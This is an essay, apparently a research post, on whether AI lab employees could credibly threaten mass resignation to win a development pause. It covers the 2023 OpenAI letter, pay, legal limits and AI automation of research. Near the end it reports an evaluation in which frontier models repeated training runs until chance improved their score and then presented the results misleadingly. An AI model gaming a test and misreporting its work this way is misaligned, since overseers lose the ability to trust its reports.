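In December 2023 Business Insider published interviews with current and former employees who said the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff. They regarded Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Some said they had felt pressure to sign, as Wccftech also reported. These are anonymous recollections from a few people, given after the threat had worked, when admitting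 to a bluff carried no risk. People who were relieved not to have moved may also have exaggerated how firmly they had decided against it.

One named person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, has described the pressure. He was a safety researcher at OpenAI at the time and did not sign the letter. He agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. The signatories did ask for two "lead independent directors", so he presumably wanted more than that. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the company told him it was for raising security concerns with the board, and also accused him of sharing sensitive information, which he denied. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he also said he had been questioned about his team's "loyalty to the company".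 This does not prove that refusing to sign harmed him, but only about 23 people had not signed by Monday night, so it would have been easy to notice who they were.

The messages from the trial also suggest that the letter was less of a spontaneous revolt than it seemed. Murati called it "our petition" in a text to Scott, and Altman was discussing with her when to deliver it. Employees who signed were siding with the chief technology officer, the chief scientist and very probably their next boss, whereas employees who sign a demand for a pause are more likely to be opposing the people who set their pay. The 97 percent figure therefore overstates how many people had privately decided to leave, and a pause letter is unlikely to come near it.

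There is better evidence that many would have left in some form. Brockman, Pachocki and a few others resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott's email about the "whole horde" dates from that weekend, when he had no obvious reason to exaggerate to his colleagues. Microsoft was also preparing to spend a huge sum on the assumption that people would come.

Murati and Sutskever have both since said that they feared for OpenAI's survival. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he was concerned that the instability would destroy the company, and called it "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares. Murati told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Both had helped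 to bring about Altman's dismissal and then to undo it, so they have a reason to remember the danger as severe. But Murati was already worried on the Monday, when she asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had his own AI company.

Her message also suggests that the threat to join Microsoft could have been a bluff even if the threat to leave OpenAI was not. Someone who never intended to work for Microsoft could still have left for Google, Anthropic or a new company. An investor in OpenAI told reporters that rivals were "crawling all over" its staff. If the board had refused the letter's demands, a large part of the staff would probably have left within weeks, some to Microsoft and many elsewhere, while others waited to see what happened. That would have been fewer than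 747 people, but a few hundred departures would have been enough to cripple a company of 770.

The directors did not need to believe every signature either. A walkout would have caused an enormous loss, and yielding would have cost little money, so on the second test even a moderate chance of a walkout should have worried anyone who valued the company. Before agreeing to a pause, managers would need to be much surer that people would leave.

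### What the dispute was about

The board said it removed Altman for a lack of candor, though people often remember the episode as a fight between safety and commerce. Shear said on the Monday that the directors had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety" and did not oppose commercializing AI. But anonymous sources told reporters at the time that Altman had clashed with directors, particularly Sutskever, over how quickly to develop and sell it.

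The sworn accounts mostly support the directors' version, although they repeatedly mention safety. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. But she described her concerns as "completely management related".

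The staff knew very little of this when they signed. According to Fung's CNN report on the letter, they complained that the board had not provided enough evidence for its charge against Altman and had negotiated in bad faith. Those complaints had some basis. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also admitted that he had taken much of the memo's contents from Murati and had not checked them with the other people involved.

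Toner blamed Murati for staying passive. She testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Fewer people might have signed if they had known that the letter's first signatory was one of the board's main sources.

The signatories' most serious allegation was that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the substance of this under oath, describing a meeting where the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which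 she would be right, but that at that point he "definitely" disagreed.

Toner's remark evidently angered the staff, but it was close to what they had agreed to when they joined. According to Hetzner, employees and investors had agreed in writing to put OpenAI's founding charter first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. If a company exists to make AGI go well, there must be some circumstances in which it should be sacrificed. Toner and the staff disagreed about whether this was one of them, and the directors had given the staff little reason to think it was.

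In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that cited Toner's position as proof that the board was unfit. Anyone who demands a pause has to defend a milder version of that position, that the lab should accept serious damage to its business for the sake of its mission. Staff might have responded differently to a clear warning about a dangerous model. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, which suggests that even a senior insider can badly misjudge what colleagues will fight for.

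OpenAI's staff showed that in five days they could overturn a decision by the board responsible for the company's mission. They had a wealthy backer, their managers' support and a demand that would do the company little harm. Staff seeking a pause would probably have none of these advantages, so the case is weak evidence that they could obtain one. It may even make a pause harder to get, because the board they defeated had the authority to order one, and any later board considering a pause must take into account that staff might leave over it.

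## Would they leave? Job offers, pay and legal limits

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Researchers who want a pause will usually have to rely on offers made to individuals, which vary widely. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. In autumn 2026 Serval, an AI startup with 100 engineering jobs to fill, was offering $30,000 signing bonuses, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026).

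A researcher can estimate her outside option, A in the first test, by listing the jobs she would accept and weighting the value of each by her chance of getting it before she needs a salary. Suppose a hypothetical research engineer has a 60 percent chance of getting a $3 million job at a rival within two months, and would otherwise take a $1 million job outside AI. Her outside option is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or $2.2 million. A star researcher with a written offer can use a probability close to 100 percent instead of 60. A safety specialist who refuses to do capabilities research must exclude most of the rival's jobs, and someone on a work visa must exclude every employer that cannot sponsor her in time.

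### Meta's hiring campaign

By the spring of 2025, senior staff had left Meta and its Llama 4 model had been poorly received, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to build a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and reportedly kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted for it (Fortune, 2025). In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new group.

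On June 30 Zuckerberg sent staff a memo naming 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* soon counted at least 16 recruits, ten of them from OpenAI. They included Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Trapit Bansal, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model. Google lost Jack Rae, a technical lead on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Apple lost Ruoming Pang, who ran its foundation model team, and Anthropic lost Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

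Meta has not published what it offered these people, and most of the well-known pay figures come from rivals or anonymous sources. Altman said in June that Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to choose a large number, since it made those who left look greedy and those who stayed look loyal. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Meta had made some very large offers, but only to a small group of leaders and not as simple cash bonuses, The Decoder reported. Meta had its own reason to play the figures down, because the next recruit would ask for the same. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI with two colleagues, called reports that the three had received $100 million bonuses "fake news".

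WIRED's sources said that Meta had offered packages of up to $300 million over four years and had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, however, Meta offered none of its 16 recruits that much. The New York Times reported a deal worth $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, had been offered a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that account "inaccurate and ridiculous".

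Meta probably offered a handful of people more than $100 million over several years. Much of the money was in Meta stock, so its value depended on the share price. This doesn't mean that a typical researcher at OpenAI could have gotten a similar offer.

### The people who refused

WIRED reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines and that none had accepted. Zuckerberg failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, but then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Anthropic lost few people. Benjamin Mann, one of its co-founders, said that summer that his colleagues saw moving to Meta as a way to make money and staying as a chance to affect the future of humanity. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese analysis of AI pay, he also confirmed that the offers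 were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create.

Some of these refusals were steps in a negotiation. Deitke reportedly turned down Meta's first offer, and Zuckerberg then met him and roughly doubled it. Tulloch had refused Meta by August 2025 but joined in October. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he was leaving by September 2026, after less than a year, and had waited until Meta launched its Muse models.

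Staying could also pay well. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). Staff could not have known this in 2025, but they knew the company was growing very fast. So refusing a rival's offer is some evidence of devotion to a mission, but weaker evidence than the size of the offer suggests.

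If a researcher with this devotion had turned down a fortune for her lab's mission and then decided that the lab had abandoned it, her threat to leave would be highly believable. But managers can be fairly sure that she will stay while she still believes in the mission.

In August 2026 a source told Axios that Amodei himself had questioned whether Anthropic's newer employees were joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero (Mills 2026, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*). A demand for a pause would raise almost exactly the same question for staff. But applicants have an obvious reason to give the answer they think Anthropic wants. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that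 the interviewer had not seemed to like it.

Candidates who turn down a lab can also influence it. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that rivals have copied some practices after hearing the same reason several times. In Hirschman's terms, these candidates combine voice with a kind of exit. They have never worked for the rival, so they risk nothing by being frank.

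### Counter-offers and departures

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared Meta's recruiting to a burglary and told staff that the company was adjusting pay and finding "creative" ways to keep people. Altman made counter-offers to individuals. In August 2025, according to The Verge, OpenAI also gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff, with the largest in the millions. At Anthropic, by contrast, Amodei said he would not match Meta's offers because it would be unfair to pay one person far more than an equally good colleague, and Mills reports that candidates there cannot negotiate their pay.

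Google had used money in this way before. In 2017 DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away from the company. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Lovely recounts this in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. Because the dispute was about control of a dangerous technology, it is a closer precedent for a dispute over a pause than most arguments over pay are. It suggests that a lab can sometimes buy off a principled threat without conceding what the staff were asking for.

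Meta soon had trouble keeping its own people. Business Insider counted at least eight departures from its superintelligence organization within about two months, Gizmodo reported, though some of those who left had worked at Meta for years. Ethan Knight left the core research group within weeks of joining, and Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left the wider organization.

Zhao did better by threatening to leave. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that he told Meta he would return to OpenAI and even signed the paperwork. Meta made him chief scientist of the new group. His threat was strong by Schelling's standards because he had a real alternative, had taken a visible step towards it and was making a demand that Meta could meet quickly. He was also acting alone, and he wanted to do more research rather than less.

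There does not seem to be a reliable count of how many of the 2025 recruits have since left. Over one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from the data company People in AI that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Those totals cover far more people than Zuckerberg's list, but they show how routine leaving has become. Managers who lose an average of more than 60 research scientists a month may not be alarmed when ten sign a letter threatening to resign.

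### New companies and deals for whole teams

Researchers who do not want to work for a rival giant can join a new company, and investors have given some of these companies hundreds of millions or billions of dollars before they had much to sell. Murati founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former OpenAI colleagues, including John Schulman, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng, and raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. In September Periodic Labs raised $300 million to automate scientific research. Its founders were Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at Google DeepMind. More than 20 researchers from the large labs joined them, including Agarwal, who had just left Meta. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024. It raised $2 billion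 in October 2025 to build models with downloadable weights. In January 2026 humans&, a startup with founders from Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million.

These companies make a threat to leave more believable when it comes from people who could found one or would be among a founder's first recruits. They help a group of two hundred less because they are small. Thinking Machines had about 50 employees when Meta came recruiting, and Periodic Labs started with a few dozen. A new company can also lose its appeal quickly. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). On July 27, 2026, Weng announced that she was leaving, citing exhaustion. Two days later, news emerged that she would lead OpenAI's research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

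Large companies sometimes hire most of a startup's research team and pay to license its technology, without buying the company. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection AI, paying about $650 million and hiring most of its roughly 70 employees. The same year, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot startup Character.ai and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, a well-known researcher who had left Google because he was frustrated by how slowly it moved. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made coding tools, and hired its chief executive and about 40 others.

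A deal of this kind is the closest the ordinary market comes to an offer for a whole group, but the buyer chooses whom to take. About 250 people remained at Windsurf and faced a few days of uncertainty until another startup bought what was left. 宁明亮Seerning warns that ordinary employees' stock options can end up worthless after such deals.

### The market in late 2026

Well-known researchers still move easily between labs, which can make a threat to leave more believable. In a single week in June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind, some question if the lab can stay at the forefront*). Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires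 OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

Reports from China give an unusually clear picture of what AI researchers below the top earn. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a few people on each leading model team earn more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), and that each large company has another 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million. Ordinary algorithm researchers, by far the largest group, earn 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $280,000 to $420,000). (ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top of the market much lower, at 20 million yuan.) One researcher said that the least an ordinary colleague would accept had doubled in a year. Ordinary researchers therefore also have good outside options, though these are worth perhaps a fiftieth of what the highest-paid researchers could get.

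Chinese employers may also be getting fewer. A recruiter told the outlet Tech Planet that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy spending on pretraining, ChinaTechNews reports. Nearly 70 specialists left the main model team of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in a year, and about 30 of them went to one competitor, Tencent. If researchers everywhere depend on a few employers, a lab that annoys them risks losing them to a rival, unless they have annoyed all the labs at once and have nowhere else to do frontier work.

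Anthropic's share sale may have influenced employees' decisions about leaving more than any job offer. Up to 2,800 of its roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million in stock, according to estimates cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). That is about half the staff, so the typical employee has much less than the $40 million average, but still enough to live without a salary and quit frontier research altogether.

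Researchers who threaten to resign may want to sell some shares first. The day after trading began, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explained that insiders still had billions of shares they could not yet sell. Until they can sell, a successful demand for a pause might wipe out much of the fortune that would let them leave. Once they have sold, their threats should be more believable, and managers will know that. On the day of the IPO, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures, but by early December it was too soon to tell whether they would happen.

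### Contracts, notice periods and visas

Most American frontier labs are based in California, which has refused to enforce almost all non-compete clauses since 1872. These clauses bar workers from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. A researcher can therefore resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, as long as she does not take files or reveal trade secrets. Since 2024 California has also treated non-competes signed in other states as void.

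British law protects departing employees less, and courts there enforce a non-compete if they find it reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for more senior researchers. Some spent the time on garden leave, when the company kept paying them but gave them no work. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

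A year is a long time in AI, and a rival may not hold a job open that long, so the restrictions weaken a DeepMind researcher's threat to join a competitor. They do little to stop her leaving for a university or taking time off, and if the company puts her on garden leave, it pays her while she does no research. A walkout from the London office could take more work out of the field for that year than the same walkout in San Francisco, where everyone could start a new job within a week. DeepMind could waive the restrictions, but that would help its rivals.

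State law decides whether non-competes are enforceable in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in April 2024 that would have banned almost all of them, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rule's failure makes little difference in San Francisco, but courts in New York, where several AI companies have offices, can still enforce a reasonable non-compete.

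A rival may pay for the unvested shares a researcher gives up by leaving, as Meta did for some recruits, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI's rebellion phase* that some elite researchers have won vesting schedules that let them keep more of their equity if they leave.

Immigration law is a much stronger constraint for the people it affects. Workers on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, generally have 60 days after their job ends, whether they resigned or lost it, to find another sponsor, change to a different status or leave the country. Many researchers at American labs came from abroad. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that four people on Meta's list of recruits had attended Tsinghua University in Beijing, though many on the list had American doctorates and some may have become permanent residents.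 Researchers from India and China often wait years for permanent residence.

Sixty days is plenty for a star whom three labs want, since an H-1B worker can start a new job as soon as the new employer has filed its petition. It is tight for an ordinary engineer competing with a hundred former colleagues. The rule also steers people towards the wrong destination from the point of view of a pause. The employers best able to sponsor someone within two months are large AI companies with immigration lawyers, while a small non-profit may never have filed a petition. A visa holder who wants to stop doing capabilities research may have to choose between resuming it at a rival and leaving the United States. If she leaves, her best-paid option may be in China, because the two countries are extending their lead in attracting top AI talent, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global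 AI Talent Race?*

### Whose threat is believable

A star researcher's threat to leave is almost always believable, because another lab will hire her within days. Her threat to give up frontier work is less believable unless she is already rich, as many stars are in late 2026. Ordinary research engineers are also credible when they threaten to leave one by one for better jobs. Unlike stars, they have to search for a new job, and many will back down if the search goes badly or the lab offers a bonus.

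Safety specialists' threats are harder to judge. Fewer employers want these specialists, and non-profits, universities and government institutes pay far less than labs do. Some can move to a lab with a better reputation for safety, such as Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence. They are also more likely than their colleagues to place a high value on acting on principle, and many took the job because of the risks that would prompt the threat. A safety specialist with savings and permanent residence who names a specific breach that would make her leave probably means it, but one with a mortgage and an H-1B visa may be just as sincere and still be unable to leave.

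A job offer to one person adds much more credibility to her own threat to resign than to a threat by two hundred people. The research engineer in the opening example had a 60 percent chance of a job at a rival if she left alone. Suppose keeping her current job is worth $4 million to her and acting on principle is worth $2 million. Her outside option is worth $2.2 million, which makes leaving worth $4.2 million, so she goes. If two hundred people leave at once and rivals can quickly hire only 50 of them, her chance of a job at a rival falls to 25 percent and her outside option to $1.5 million. Leaving is now worth $3.5 million, so she stays unless acting together is worth at least another $500,000 to her.

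The job market could probably absorb two hundred people eventually. At the rate 宁明亮Seerning reports, Meta alone hires that many research scientists in about three months. But that is longer than an H-1B worker has to find a new job after quitting. Rival companies may also hesitate to hire people who just quit to slow down AI, since they could do it again.

Separate offers also make it easier for managers to split a group. The people with the best offers are usually the ones the lab needs most, so managers can match those few offers privately and leave everyone else in a weak bargaining position.

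Small teams can avoid much of this by moving together. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Meta. According to The Decoder, two other researchers whom Meta hired from OpenAI in July 2025 had also joined OpenAI from Google as a pair. If three or four people who run an important part of a lab's training work threaten to leave together, and a rival is known to want all of them, managers have good reason to believe them. A group of hundreds would need something much closer to Microsoft's 2023 guarantee, or members with enough savings to do without one.

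## Would the lab be hurt? Replacing researchers with people and AI

Right after a walkout, a lab would still have its chips, code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). It could keep selling its existing models, and customers might notice nothing for weeks. The damage would mostly be to the next model. The size of the damage, L in the second test, depends on what the researchers take with them and how quickly other people or AI systems can make up for it.

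### What leaves and what stays

Researchers who resign take their unwritten knowledge of training runs with them. A lab's code records the settings that worked, but often not the ones that failed or why researchers rejected them. If a large training run goes wrong halfway through, someone has to decide whether to carry on, return to an earlier point or change the data, and a bad guess can waste weeks of computing time. Their replacements can learn this, but partly by repeating mistakes the lab has already made.

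Anthropic evidently thinks some of what its staff know would help competitors even in summary. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

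The lab also loses judgment about which experiments are worth running. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more chips) has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. People find most of those methods, which suggests that losing researchers would hurt the lab. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the lab keeps all of that. If 200 of 1,000 researchers leave, the other 800 have 25 percent more computing power each. That could make up for a good part of the loss if a shortage of chips was holding back their research, but very little if they lacked ideas.

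Teams that have worked together for years are hard to rebuild too, since their members know whose results to trust and who can fix what. Investors may also lose confidence, although they don't always. In September 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, chief research officer and a vice president of research announced on the same day that they were leaving. A week later the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in a deal it had been negotiating before they left. Investors might react differently if two hundred people resigned and said the next model was dangerous.

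### Research on losing star scientists

It is hard to measure what an organization loses when good people resign, because they may be leaving a project that is already failing. Economists have avoided this problem by studying scientists who died or were forced out by a government.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' rate of publication, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down. This decline is in addition to the loss of the papers the dead scientists would have written.

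*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study how an inventor's death affected co-inventors. Eight years after the death, co-inventors were earning about 4 percent less than comparable people who had not lost one. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15 percent. Close-knit teams accounted for most of the effect. This fits the idea that collaborators build up something together that none of them can take to a new partner.

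A closer parallel to a mass walkout is the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, starting in 1933. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares departments that lost people with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Departments recovered from the loss of buildings, but the loss of scientists hurt output for decades, seemingly in part because departments without their stars struggled to attract other good scientists.

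Another of Waldinger's papers, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), is less encouraging for researchers who want their threat to hurt. He found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed were no less productive after the dismissals, even when the colleagues they had lost were outstanding. The departments mainly lost the work the dismissed scientists would have done themselves. A frontier lab's staff depend on one another far more than 1930s mathematicians did, so the work of those who stayed would probably suffer more. But a lab can offer replacements millions of dollars, which a university department could not.

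A loss that hurts an organization may do little harm to its field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field but outsiders published about 8 percent more, often in highly cited papers. Some of these outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. AI researchers are not obviously holding back newcomers in this way, but after a walkout, a few replacements may have better ideas than the people who left.

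### xAI and OpenAI after their departures

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people, and half of that founding team had left by February 2026. Axios (2026) reported on February 12 that he was reorganizing the company after two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced they were leaving. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI earlier that month, which gave him another reason to reorganize it.

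xAI released new models throughout. Igor Babuschkin, one of its most important engineers, left in August 2025, and the company released Grok 4.1 three months later. It offered the public a test version of the next model, Grok 4.20, in the same month that Wu and Ba announced they were leaving. Its largest project did slip. Musk had promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025 and then postponed it to 2026. But he announced that delay before Wu and Ba left, so it can't be a result of their departure, and it might even be one of the causes.

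OpenAI lost more people in 2024. Sutskever left in May and Schulman in August, and Murati, Bob McGrew and Zoph announced their departures in September. The Wall Street Journal counted more than two dozen senior or long-serving people who left that year. OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. Its models improved on a capability index that Anthropic uses, from 127 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

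An outside observer would struggle to see any effect of the departures in that series of releases. But OpenAI had shown an early version of o1 two weeks before Murati's departure, so the people who left had helped create the method behind much of the improvement. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. The 15-point gain on the same index must therefore have come mostly from the later stage, where this method has the model learn by trial and error.

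GPT-4.5 was disappointing by comparison. It scored only 137, even though its pretraining loss was much lower, at about 0.876 against 0.904. In December 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's work towards GPT-5 was behind schedule and very expensive. The newspaper blamed a shortage of good training data, among other things, and said that losing staff had made a difficult task harder. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the delay the departures caused.

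Both labs also kept adding chips and hiring, and both had people ready to take over. Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman in 2023, replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. The departures were also spread over months or years. When one expert leaves, the remaining experts can teach a successor, which is impossible if they all leave on the same day. So xAI and OpenAI are good evidence that a lab can survive a steady loss of famous people, but weak evidence that it could survive a coordinated walkout.

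Meta had a worse experience. In May 2025, shortly after Llama 4 disappointed, Business Insider reported that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on Meta's first Llama paper had left. That doesn't prove their absence caused the trouble either, but Zuckerberg's hiring campaign suggests he thought Meta lacked the people it needed.

### Is AI taking over the work?

So far replacement has meant finding other people. Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI researchers' power was near its peak because they were trying to build systems that could do their jobs. They were irreplaceable for the moment, he wrote, but if they succeeded, companies could replace them with computer chips, and they would lose their leverage before everyone else. He expected staff to have real influence over matters such as military contracts, but not to stop their employers from automating research, because that was what the companies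 wanted most. That September, staff spoke to CNN about losing bargaining power.

Companies' own figures can make AI seem closer to replacing researchers than it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. But that figure measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total.

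What agents can finish on their own is better evidence. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents were good at monitoring training runs, but they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

Inventing a new method is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to devise a new training technique that would score better than a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch compared their results with those of a method human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had not seen. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 15 percent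 of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have done so by copying existing techniques.

Both models also repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then presented their results misleadingly, so somebody had to check everything they did. Newer models did not fully match the published method, even though they had probably learned about it in training. The test covered one technique, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast, but the results suggest that in October 2026 a lab could not have replaced its best researchers with agents.

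Google's experience was similar at the time. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, though it was automating some parts with people still involved. But by the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Automation could have advanced in those weeks, but Kavukcuoglu may also have been using a looser standard than the report did.

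METR's assessment points to a bigger effect at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Faster researchers are not the same as replaceable ones

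Managers cannot tell from a speed-up alone, even a large one, how many researchers they could do without. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If AI reduces the time they spend on coding to zero, they can spend all their time on the other half, and their output doubles. As a commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR worked out, better AI coding cannot raise their output any further.

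Now suppose half of them leave. The lab loses half of what it would have produced if everyone had stayed, and a rival with the same AI and a full staff would work twice as fast. Managers who compare the lab's output with last year's may still think they can cope, because the remaining half can produce as much as the whole staff did before AI. As long as AI needs people to direct it, it increases how much output the lab loses when each researcher leaves. Researchers' power could therefore keep growing until shortly before AI can work without them.

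AI raises r, the share of the leavers' output that the lab replaces, only if the people who stay can direct the leavers' agents as well as their own. If 200 of 1,000 researchers leave and the other 800 each raise their output by 10 percent, the lab recovers 80 researchers' worth of work, and r is 0.4. If they each raise it by 25 percent, the lab recovers everything. The higher figure is doubtful for now because people have to check the agents' work. A lab that tried to get through a walkout this way would also have fewer people checking more AI-written research, which is close to what many of the leavers would fear.

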